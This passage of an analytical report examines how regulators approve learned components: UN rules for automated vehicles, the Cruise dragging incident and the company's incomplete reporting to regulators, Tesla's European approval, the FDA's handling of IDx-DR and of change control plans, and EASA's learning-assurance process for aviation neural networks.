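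An authority also audits the maker's safety concept and has the car tested on a track and on the road. The regulation has no separate requirements for neural networks or training data, so the evidence about the learned part consists mainly of test results and whatever the auditor asks to see. The regulation's restrictions made this evidence easier to accept because they exclude most of the situations in which perception is hardest. Germany's vehicle authority granted the first approval under the regulation in December 2021, to Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot.

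### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for rides in driverless cars at any hour throughout San Francisco. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

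According to the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, the system had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact and had failed to recognise that the pedestrian was under the car. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a minor collision, which is normally the safe thing to do. Because of the perception error, the car pulled over with her underneath and injured her further. An attentive human driver would have known that something was wrong and stopped to look.

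Cruise's handling of the facts did it more damage. A law firm Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before staff met regulators the next day. The staff planned to rely on the full video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

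California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for withholding information. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November, and its chief executive resigned. The company later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

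California's permits depended on information from Cruise. Regulators had no direct access to the car's recordings, so they could not judge the perception failure until the company showed them the full video.

### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries with type approval and a Global Technical Regulation that countries with self-certification can also adopt.

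Under the global rules described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. It must test them in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and prove that its simulations are credible. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Once vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record safety data that authorities can examine. The reporting and recorded data would make it harder to hide an incident like the Cruise dragging, though the manufacturer still writes the reports.

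The rules rely more on management, a safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session published by GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle regulation website. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the rules set no single performance threshold.

This approach suits learned components because a manufacturer can argue from data, tests and monitoring without tracing requirements to a model's weights. None of the requirements listed above is specific to neural networks, so the manufacturer has to provide evidence about training data in the safety case. How demanding that is will depend on the assessor. Draft guidance on applying the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, explains how to assess simulations and safety cases but adds no obligations.

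Governments with very different systems supported the work. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a January session in which the American delegate said the United States was proud of the work and would publish the draft for public comment. China's delegate welcomed the work but wanted more, and described a national regulation that builds on the draft with more detailed provisions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

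### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system, so the new UN rules on driverless vehicles do not cover it. European law lets a national authority approve technology that does not fit existing rules if the manufacturer shows the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. The approval is valid only in that country until other countries accept it or the EU extends it to all member states.

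The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was the first to approve Tesla's system. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium followed by mid-June 2026, although Tesla still had to pass some tests in Belgium (Shahan, 2026, *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*). Germany's transport minister backed EU-wide approval in October, and Tesla offered to rename the system (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). The system is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving".

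EU-wide approval needs the support of 55% of member states, or 15 of 27, which must also represent 65% of the population. Prior (2026) reports in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* that Italy's support in November brought the total to 12. The vote may take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe based on one national decision. Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026) reports that Tesla asked the authorities to keep the safety file behind the approval sealed. Independent researchers therefore cannot check what evidence the file contains about the network.

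The approved system could at first exceed speed limits by up to 50%. In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, which cut the margin to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). An authority could restrict how far the system exceeded speed limits without knowing anything about its weights.

Because the driver remains responsible, the system's safety also depends, as it did in Florida, on whether the car can tell whether the driver is paying attention. Popa reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel.

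### Permits in the United States and China

The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving. NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021 and can order recalls, while states decide who may operate on their roads. To run a driverless service in California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, and to carry paying passengers it needs another from the Public Utilities Commission. It must describe where and when its vehicles can operate, and certify that it has tested them and considers them safe.

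China requires prior approval. Its industry ministry and three other agencies set up a pilot programme for Level 3 and 4 cars in November 2023, and the ministry granted the first two Level 3 permits in December 2025. They allow a Changan car to drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox car to do so at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

| Approval | Main evidence | Evidence about the learned part |
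| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 157 | Audit of the safety concept, track and road tests | Test results, and documents that the auditor requests |
| UN rules of 2026 | Audited management, safety case, tests, monitoring in use | Whatever the safety case needs to support its claims |
| European approval of Tesla's system | Proof of safety equivalent to existing rules | In a sealed file |
| California driverless permit | The company's description, testing and certification | Mainly the company's own judgement |
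| Chinese Level 3 permit | Tests and a safety assessment before approval | Mainly performance on the permitted roads and at permitted speeds |

None of these approvals sets a minimum amount of training data or a maximum error rate for a network. Authorities limit the risk mainly by restricting where the car drives, checking how the whole vehicle performs, or keeping a person responsible.

### What fleet data can show

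Makers of automated vehicles increasingly cite their driving records as evidence of safety. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has the strongest case. In 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet that cut injuries by 80% would need about 2.5 million miles to demonstrate an improvement, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Critics can still question the comparison, because Waymo's own staff chose the human benchmark and its cars drove only where and when the company considered them ready. The cars have also driven too few miles to show that they cause fewer deaths.

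Even neutral researchers find it hard to choose a benchmark. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because vehicles improved, so a new automated car should be compared with other new cars rather than the average car on the road.

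Tesla's figures are harder to interpret because a person supervises the system and can take over when driving becomes difficult. A low crash rate reflects the driver and software together, so it gives little indication of how often the software would crash without supervision.

When NHTSA closed its Florida investigation in 2017, it used Tesla's data to report that crashes that set off airbags had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed its automatic steering feature. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, sued for the data and found that most of the cars had gaps in their recorded mileage. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. Those cars may not represent the whole fleet, but the missing mileage made NHTSA's figure unreliable.

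A similar argument is now under way in Europe, where Tesla promotes its safety data in support of approval, while Machnig (2026), in *FSD Supervised in Europa*, cites fatal crashes in the United States as a reason for caution. Individual crashes cannot establish a rate, so they do not refute Tesla's claim of fewer crashes. According to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026), a Reuters investigation in October found that the evidence for this claim was weaker than Tesla says, which is a more serious challenge.

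## 2018 to 2026: medical devices that change after approval

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor looking at the images. The neural networks that the agency approved in the 1990s helped professionals read smears and mammograms, whereas IDx-DR was for clinics where nobody could read a retinal image. Its model was frozen, meaning that it did not keep learning in use. Over the next six years, the FDA worked out how manufacturers could change such models without filing a new application each time.

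### The IDx-DR trial

More than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision to diabetic retinopathy each year. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR lets family doctors' clinics test for the disease. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and one algorithm checks that the images are clear enough. A second algorithm then determines whether the patient has "more than mild" disease and should see a specialist.

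The second algorithm has separate detectors for individual signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and another learned component combines their results. This resembles the modular design that Kurd and Kelly suggested in 2003, because a reviewer can at least see what each detector is for. But the main evidence was a clinical trial, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

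The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in 2017. The staff who photographed their eyes had never done this before and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes. Three expert readers graded these images by majority vote without seeing IDx-DR's results. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

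| | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target agreed in advance | Result (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8 to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that IDx-DR exceeded both targets. The trial showed that its sensitivity was above 75%, which was the formal test, but not that it was above the 85% target. The measured sensitivity was higher than 85%, but its confidence interval extends well below that figure. Forty patients had no complete expert grading. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which would still have passed the formal test.

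In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard, so 87% was a good result. But it was ten percentage points lower than an almost identical system had achieved on a laboratory dataset. The laboratory experts had graded the same images that the software saw, whereas the trial's experts had better images than the software, which used photographs taken by novices.

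Abràmoff and colleagues call IDx-DR the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA authorised in any field. This is a slight overstatement, since AutoPap could already pass up to a quarter of Pap smears with no human review, though people read the rest. No one checked IDx-DR's results, so its mistakes mattered more than PAPNET's. Of the 581 trial patients it cleared, 25 had the disease, and such patients might not be tested again for a year. It also failed to flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The manufacturer had not designed it to find glaucoma, but an eye specialist would probably have noticed. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts contractual liability in place of the doctor, which is unusual.

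A later validation study tested IDx-DR on images from a diabetes care system in Hoorn, the Netherlands. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that IDx-DR found 91% of cases that needed referral when specialists graded the images by one standard, but only 68% when they used another. Interpreting a sensitivity figure therefore requires knowing which standard the specialists used.

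### Why retraining is hard to regulate

Under the FDA's ordinary rules, a manufacturer must file again if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. IDx's successor company did this in 2021 for a modified IDx-DR with a new user interface. According to Innolitics, the company supplied software tests and a study showing that untrained operators could take good enough images, but no new clinical data.

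These rules work better for a new interface than for a retrained network. Retraining can shift every weight, so almost any retraining could significantly affect safety. A manufacturer may wait months for each improvement if it files every time it retrains, but if it never retrains, its model may become less accurate as clinics buy new cameras and see different patients.

Testing the new version is also hard. The IDx-DR trial had 198 patients with the disease, and its confidence interval for sensitivity was more than nine percentage points wide. A retrained version whose sensitivity had fallen from 87% to 84% could easily look unchanged in a trial of that size. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many patients.

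A team that retrains often is also more likely to produce a version that looks better only by chance. Suppose it produces 20 versions that are no better than the original, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the team tests all 20 on the same patients and releases the one that scores best, that version may have scored well only by chance.

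### Predetermined change control plans

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed that manufacturers describe in their first application the changes they planned to make to a device and how they would make and test them. If the agency approved both, the manufacturer could later make those changes without seeking approval again. The FDA began approving such plans as early as 2020, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency published an action plan in 2021 and detailed guidance years later.

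Congress gave predetermined change control plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer does not need a new application for a change consistent with an approved plan. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024.

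A plan has three parts. The table gives an invented example of each, for a maker that wants to retrain its eye-screening system for a second type of camera.

| Part of the plan | What it might contain |
| --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Retrain the network to accept images from camera B as well as camera A |
| Modification protocol | Collect images from clinics that supplied no training data. Release the new version only if it is at least as accurate as the old one, within a stated margin, on both cameras |
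| Impact assessment | The network might improve on camera B and get worse on camera A, which is why the protocol tests both |

The manufacturer could not use this plan to make the system diagnose glaucoma, because that would be a new intended use. It also could not release a version that failed the test and then argue that the margin had been too strict. In effect, the device becomes a series of frozen models, and the FDA reviews the test that each must pass instead of each model.

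In December 2025, the FDA approved a plan for future changes to UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the treatment plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood glucose readings, meals and symptoms, and the app calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists six categories of change that the company may make.

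One permitted change is to take glucose readings from a new source, such as Apple's health software. Before release, the company must run automated tests to check that the new code works, both alone and with the rest of the app, and that it hasn't broken existing features. Every test must pass. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly, with no errors in converting units. American meters show 108 mg/dL where European ones show 6 mmol/L, so a conversion error could be dangerous. The company must then tell users about the change.

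The company would need to file a new application if it departed from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, or if it made a major change to the intended use. Offering the app to people with type 1 diabetes, whom the current label excludes, would almost certainly require a new application.

The plan is less clear about which changes to dosing are allowed. Every change must preserve the app's fixed dosing logic and core clinical decisions, yet the company may add carbohydrate counting and corrections before meals, which sound like new dosing logic. The FDA presumably sees them as further ways of following a doctor's instructions, but it does not explain in its summary where the limit lies.

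The company can promise a 100% pass rate partly because none of the six categories involves retraining a model. A manufacturer that retrains an image classifier can only promise that its error rate is probably below some limit.

### Evidence behind the authorised devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and about three-quarters were in radiology. It had 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The agency authorised ten such devices in the first decade after 1995, but 253 in 2024 alone.

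When the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,247 entries, 96% of them had come through the 510(k) route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. A manufacturer using this route shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. IDx-DR's trial was therefore unusually thorough for an authorised AI device.

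In 2025, John Lin and colleagues published a review in JAMA Health Forum of the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Almost half of the summaries did not describe the study design, about 95% gave no demographic information, and fewer than 1% reported outcomes for patients. The FDA's reviewers may have seen some of this information in the confidential applications. But a hospital choosing a device has only the summary, and without demographic data it cannot tell whether the test patients resembled its own.

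In the same journal, Branden Lee and colleagues counted recalls among 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This suggests that better testing before release would have caught some of the faults, though many recalls are software corrections that involve no harm to anyone.

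Recalls and incident reports also miss the failure that matters most for a learned component, a gradual loss of accuracy. A clinic learns that its software missed a case only when somebody finds the disease another way, perhaps years later. The mammography aids had already exposed this weakness in recalls and incident reports. Boris Babic and colleagues reviewed the FDA's incident database for about 950 AI devices and judged it insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

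### The first devices built on language models

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc's maker announced FDA clearance of what it calls the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The claim is hard to check because the FDA's documents describe a "Conversation Service" that patients can talk to, but never mention a language model. The law firm Steptoe, in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, treats the announced clearance as the December 2025 decision, but the consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), thought it might be a later one.

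The Medical Futurist states that no authorised device used generative AI as of September 2026. Accounts can conflict on this point because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* has not identified devices that use it. The FDA has said it plans to identify them, and it encourages manufacturers to include the information in their public summaries.

If the company's account is right, the design explains why clearance was fairly easy. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. Engineers can trace that algorithm to requirements and test it with conventional methods. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. NASA's engineers had protected their F-15 similarly, by keeping the learned component from making the final decision.

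The FDA accepted UpDoc as equivalent to an older insulin calculator. The evidence was software documentation, a risk analysis, cybersecurity information and studies of whether patients and doctors could use the app safely. The decision summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". Innolitics traces the product to a randomised trial of a voice-based insulin assistant at Stanford, which finished in 2022, but the FDA's summary does not rely on it.

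The fixed algorithm cannot protect a patient if the conversation software passes it the wrong number. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, the algorithm will calculate a dose for 150 instead of 115. Asking the patient to confirm each number would catch many such errors, and the doctor's maximum dose would limit the damage from the rest. The FDA's summary does not give an error rate for this step, which would be the most useful single figure about the learned part.

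Europe had certified a language-model device earlier. In April 2025, VDE (2025), a German technology association, announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed in class IIb, the second-highest of Europe's four main risk classes for medical devices. VDE called it the first AI tool for clinical decision support to reach that class, although VDE's experts had worked with the company. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* reports that Prof. Valmed answers medical professionals' questions by searching a database of validated sources and gives references.

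This is a much broader task than adjusting insulin, and the model's output reaches the user without passing through a fixed algorithm. The safeguard is a trained reader who can check the references, much as a cytotechnologist checked the images that PAPNET selected. It is difficult to judge how well this works. European law requires manufacturers to publish a summary of clinical evidence only for implants and devices in the highest class, so outsiders know less about the case for Prof. Valmed than about the one for UpDoc.

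Some language-model tools may not need FDA authorisation. American law excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA reinterpreted this exclusion in its 2026 guidance. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes the researcher William Lotter, who thinks some risk predictions the FDA would previously have regulated may now fall outside its rules. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exclusion.

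### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and stresses that it changes no policy. If the agency moves as slowly as it did after 2019, firm rules could be years away.

The FDA suggests grading each function on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing a person's action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Aviation's assurance levels depend mainly on this kind of severity. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each combination of grades would require, or how the grades relate to its existing device classes.

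The agency is considering a model for evidence based on how doctors qualify. Benchmark tests, roughly equivalent to written examinations, would come first. The manufacturer would then confirm the software's performance in a clinical setting, for example by running it alongside doctors without affecting care, or by having it talk to actors trained to play patients.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a regulatory consultant, finds these methods reasonable but says an earlier step is missing. Manufacturers normally derive a test's pass mark from the product's written requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for software whose answers vary. Engineers certifying aircraft software faced the same problem in the 1990s. Benchmarks can measure a language model's answers, but someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable.

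Generative AI adds another way for a device to change after approval. Many manufacturers build on a general model from another company, and that company may update it without asking them. A change control plan is little help here, because it covers changes the manufacturer plans and tests itself. The FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could detect such updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, which device makers could then cite with permission. The manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device.

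### Faster approval or more evidence

The discussion paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

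IDx-DR shows how delaying approval can harm patients. Suppose half of patients with diabetic eye disease have their eyes examined on time, and doctors detect 73% of the cases they examine, the best figure from the earlier studies. They would find about 37 of every 100 cases. IDx-DR would find about 87 if every patient took the test. Not every patient would, and some would ignore a referral, but the system could miss far more cases than it did in its trial and still improve on existing care. The same argument applies to updates, because patients are left with the worse version while the manufacturer waits for permission.

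The case for caution rests largely on mammography. Nine years after the FDA approved the first computer aid for reading mammograms, Joshua Fenton's team reported finding no clear benefit. By then, many clinics had bought the aids and changed their working practices. A regulator that approves a device on weak evidence may find it hard to withdraw the device later, especially if nobody is collecting the data needed to justify it.

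Doctors' groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. This seems fair, since doctors don't have time to test a language model themselves. Holding developers responsible would also give them a financial reason to monitor their products.

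Accepting less evidence before approval in return for monitoring afterwards makes most sense when mistakes show up quickly. People who use an insulin app already measure their blood glucose, so the company could learn within weeks whether its instructions were working. But a patient whom eye-screening software wrongly clears may notice nothing for years. To measure such misses, clinics would have to send a random sample of cleared patients to a specialist. At the trial's error rate, about four in every 100 would have the disease.

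That kind of monitoring costs money, and the FDA has not settled whether existing law would let it require it. Lenz thinks the agency may need new legal powers to carry out its ideas for monitoring. Under existing guidance, the FDA can allow some devices onto the market with open questions that later data should answer, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so.

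## 2018 to 2021: aviation committees define assurance for learning

While the FDA was deciding how an approved model could change, aviation authorities still had no method for approving even a fixed one. Companies had begun to ask for one. Thales, a French avionics maker, first approached EASA in November 2018 about a cockpit system with an AI assistant, according to Aviation Today (2021). Over the next three years, industry committees worked out why the existing standards did not suit machine learning, and EASA worked with a start-up on a process that might suit it.

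### Two groups look for the gaps

EUROCAE, the European body that publishes aviation standards alongside RTCA, announced a new committee on artificial intelligence, WG-114, in June 2019. The committee worked with G-34, its counterpart at the engineering society SAE International, to write standards for certifying AI in aircraft and in ground equipment such as air traffic control systems. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) reports that the joint group had more than 500 engineers by February 2021. The FAA, EASA, NASA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities took part, and employees of Airbus and Thales co-chaired the European side.

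A smaller group published first. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research group at Texas A&M University, ran a project with engineers from Airbus, Boeing, Embraer, Honeywell, Thales and other manufacturers. Two NASA researchers and seven FAA employees also contributed. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) conclude in *AFE 87*, their summary of the project's findings, that certifying safety-critical systems with this kind of AI was "unattainable using existing certification tools and processes". They also found little research on assuring the safety of machine learning, although a great deal had been published on the technology.

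American airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function "under all foreseeable operating conditions". For a camera system, those conditions include rain, icing, snow, dust, changing light and a worn sensor, in more combinations than anyone can list. Redman and colleagues drew four questions from this problem:

- What performance would show that a system does its job in all those conditions?
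- How can a developer tell whether training data are correct and complete?
- When does a model need retraining, and how much?
- Can a simple monitor protect every kind of learned component?

They thought monitors could keep an aircraft safe if the monitors could detect and stop bad behaviour quickly enough, which NASA's engineers had found difficult to do on the F-15. They also expected the first learned components in commercial aircraft to be frozen models.

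The joint committee's analysis, the Statement of Concerns, came out in spring 2021. EUROCAE had promised it within six months in its *New working group* notice, but it took almost two years. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is the American edition, a 61-page review of whether aerospace standards are compatible with the way engineers normally develop machine learning. EUROCAE's notice for *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) describes the review as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". The committee also proposed a staged plan for a new standard and uses for AI in the air and on the ground, according to AIN (2021).

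Gabreau and colleagues, who helped lead the work, describe four main gaps. One is in specification, part of which moves into the training data. If the data define correct behaviour, nobody can say that the data are wrong, so developers still need some requirements written independently of the data.

Existing standards also give no way to judge whether data represent the conditions a system will meet. Verification is another gap, because a small change to the training data or to an input might change a network's behaviour in ways that ordinary tests miss. The last gap is explanation. Networks learn correlations, but an accident investigator wants to know causes, and a pilot needs a much shorter explanation than an engineer does.

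The committee planned to keep the existing standards and add a new one between them. System-level standards would still determine what a learned component had to do, and DO-178C would still cover the code that ran it. To decide what the new standard should require, a subgroup went through each step of developing a model and asked what could go wrong, what the worst plausible effect would be, and how a developer could prevent or catch the problem. For example, if someone labelling images marked a taxiway as a runway, the network might learn to report taxiways as runways. The standard could therefore require a second person to check the labels, with stricter checks at higher assurance levels.

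Gabreau and colleagues expected the first edition of ED-324/ARP6983 in 2022. That edition, which covers models that do not learn in use, was still a draft well after that date. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (February 2026) still listed DO-178 among the standards that are insufficient for developing AI-based systems.

### EASA's roadmap and its work with Daedalean

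In February 2020 EASA published its own roadmap for approving AI, without waiting for the committee. Approval would come in stages, starting with systems that assist people and ending with autonomous ones. The roadmap has four "building blocks". A trustworthiness analysis covers safety, security and ethics. Learning assurance covers the development of the model, and explainability covers what people need to know about its results. Safety risk mitigation adds protection where developers cannot understand the model well enough.

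By then, EASA was working with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up founded in 2016 to build an autopilot that could fly without a pilot. Their first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and studied a landing aid that finds runways in camera images. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied a system that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), an updated version of the second project's report, describes both projects.

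EASA called the first report a "first major step" towards defining learning assurance. EASA (2021) went further when it announced the second report, saying the first project had shown that neural networks were feasible in safety-critical uses. That claim is based on an analysis of how a developer could proceed, since neither project certified a product.

Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show, with justified confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training. The finished system must meet its requirements, cope with disturbances and generalise well enough to new inputs. Developers do much of this work on the data, the training and the tests of the trained system rather than on the code.

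### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers often draw development as a V, with the left side running down from the system's requirements to its code and the right side running up from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. The process from the first joint project looks like a W because it has two dips. In the first, the team trains a model and verifies it on the team's own computers. In the second, the team moves the model to the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again.

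EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* applies much of this process to the landing aid. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network detects whether each image contains a runway and estimates the positions of its four corners. Conventional software combines the estimates from successive images, and a cockpit display shows the pilot the result.

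**Requirements.** The team writes requirements for the learned component, including its operational design domain (the conditions in which it is designed to work). For the landing aid, these conditions include altitude, angle of approach, time of day and rain. The team also decides how to measure performance. Suitable measures include precision (the share of reported runways that are real), recall (the share of real runways that the network reports) and how closely the outline the network draws matches the true one.

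These requirements come from the system's requirements in the usual way. But the team can't refine them into enough detail to code from, so it uses them to specify the data instead.

The landing aid's developers collect images, and several people independently mark the runway's corners in each one and check the labels. EASA wants developers to be able to trace every image to its source and reproduce every change they make to it, such as adjusting its brightness. The developers also collect the images with the same camera that the aircraft will use, because a different one could introduce errors. NASA's F-15 team had a similar mismatch when it trained a network on data for the wrong engine nozzles.

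To check that the data are complete, the team can divide the operating conditions into boxes and count the images in each. With ten bands of altitude, nine of approach angle, 15 of time of day, and rain or no rain, there are 2,700 boxes. Two more conditions with ten bands each would make 270,000. At 20 images per box, the team would have to label 5.4 million images.

Even full boxes would not cover everything, since nobody can list every possible background to a runway. EASA therefore suggests a separate program that estimates whether images come from the intended conditions. It must accept suitable data and reject unsuitable data, which the team can test without labelling any runways. Such a program can still miss differences that matter. The second network in Luettig and colleagues' lighting system, for example, failed to reject an unfamiliar green LED.

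This was the least mature part of the process. EASA later reported, based on a research project, that developers often did not address completeness and representativeness and lacked suitable tools.

Before training starts, the team records which network it chose, how it will train it, how it will set the starting weights and what performance it expects. It then trains the network several times on slightly different data. If replacing a few images produces a noticeably different model, the result depends too much on chance. The guidelines that Aston University and Lloyd's Register tested in the 1990s had also recommended repeated training runs.

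To verify the model, the team measures its performance on test images that a separate group prepares and the network's designers cannot access. The team then tries harder cases, including camera noise, fog, inputs designed to mislead the network and images at the edge of the operating conditions. EASA considered formal proof promising, but the methods available in 2021 could generally check only small regions around particular inputs.

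If the network does badly, the team may have to go back to the data or the training. It may then need a new set of test images, because repeatedly adjusting a model to pass the same test is in effect training it on that test.

To prepare a trained model for the aircraft, the team freezes it, removes the parts that only training needed, and converts it to a format that the aircraft's computer can run. Storing the weights with fewer digits would save memory but might change the network's outputs, so the team must account for this during training and test the model with the shortened weights.

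Hardware was a particular problem. Neural networks run fastest on graphics processors, which do many calculations at once. But parts of these chips can interfere with each other in complicated ways, and their timing can vary from run to run. Existing guidance on aircraft hardware did not cover the interference or the variation in timing.

During integration, the team runs the test images again on the aircraft's hardware and explains any difference from the earlier results. It also makes conventional checks, such as measuring memory use and the longest time a calculation can take. The team then tests the network while it is connected to the camera and the rest of the system. For more critical uses, independent reviewers then check that the data met their requirements and that the network performs as promised. The final tests, against the system's original requirements, use conventional methods.

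The W-shaped process restores part of the traceability that developers lost when they used neural networks. A reviewer can trace a requirement about rain to the rainy images in the training data, and from there to the test results for rain, but not to particular weights. The process doesn't set a minimum number of images or a maximum error rate, so the developer has to propose both and convince the authority to accept them.

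### How much a test can show

EASA also asks for a "quantifiable" guarantee about generalisation. This usually takes the form of a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between the error rate that developers measure and the true error rate in use. Its two tolerances are ε, the largest acceptable gap, and δ, the probability that the real gap is larger because the data happened to be unrepresentative.

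One approach calculates the bound from the training data and the complexity of the type of model. In the version EASA gives, the gap is less than

√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

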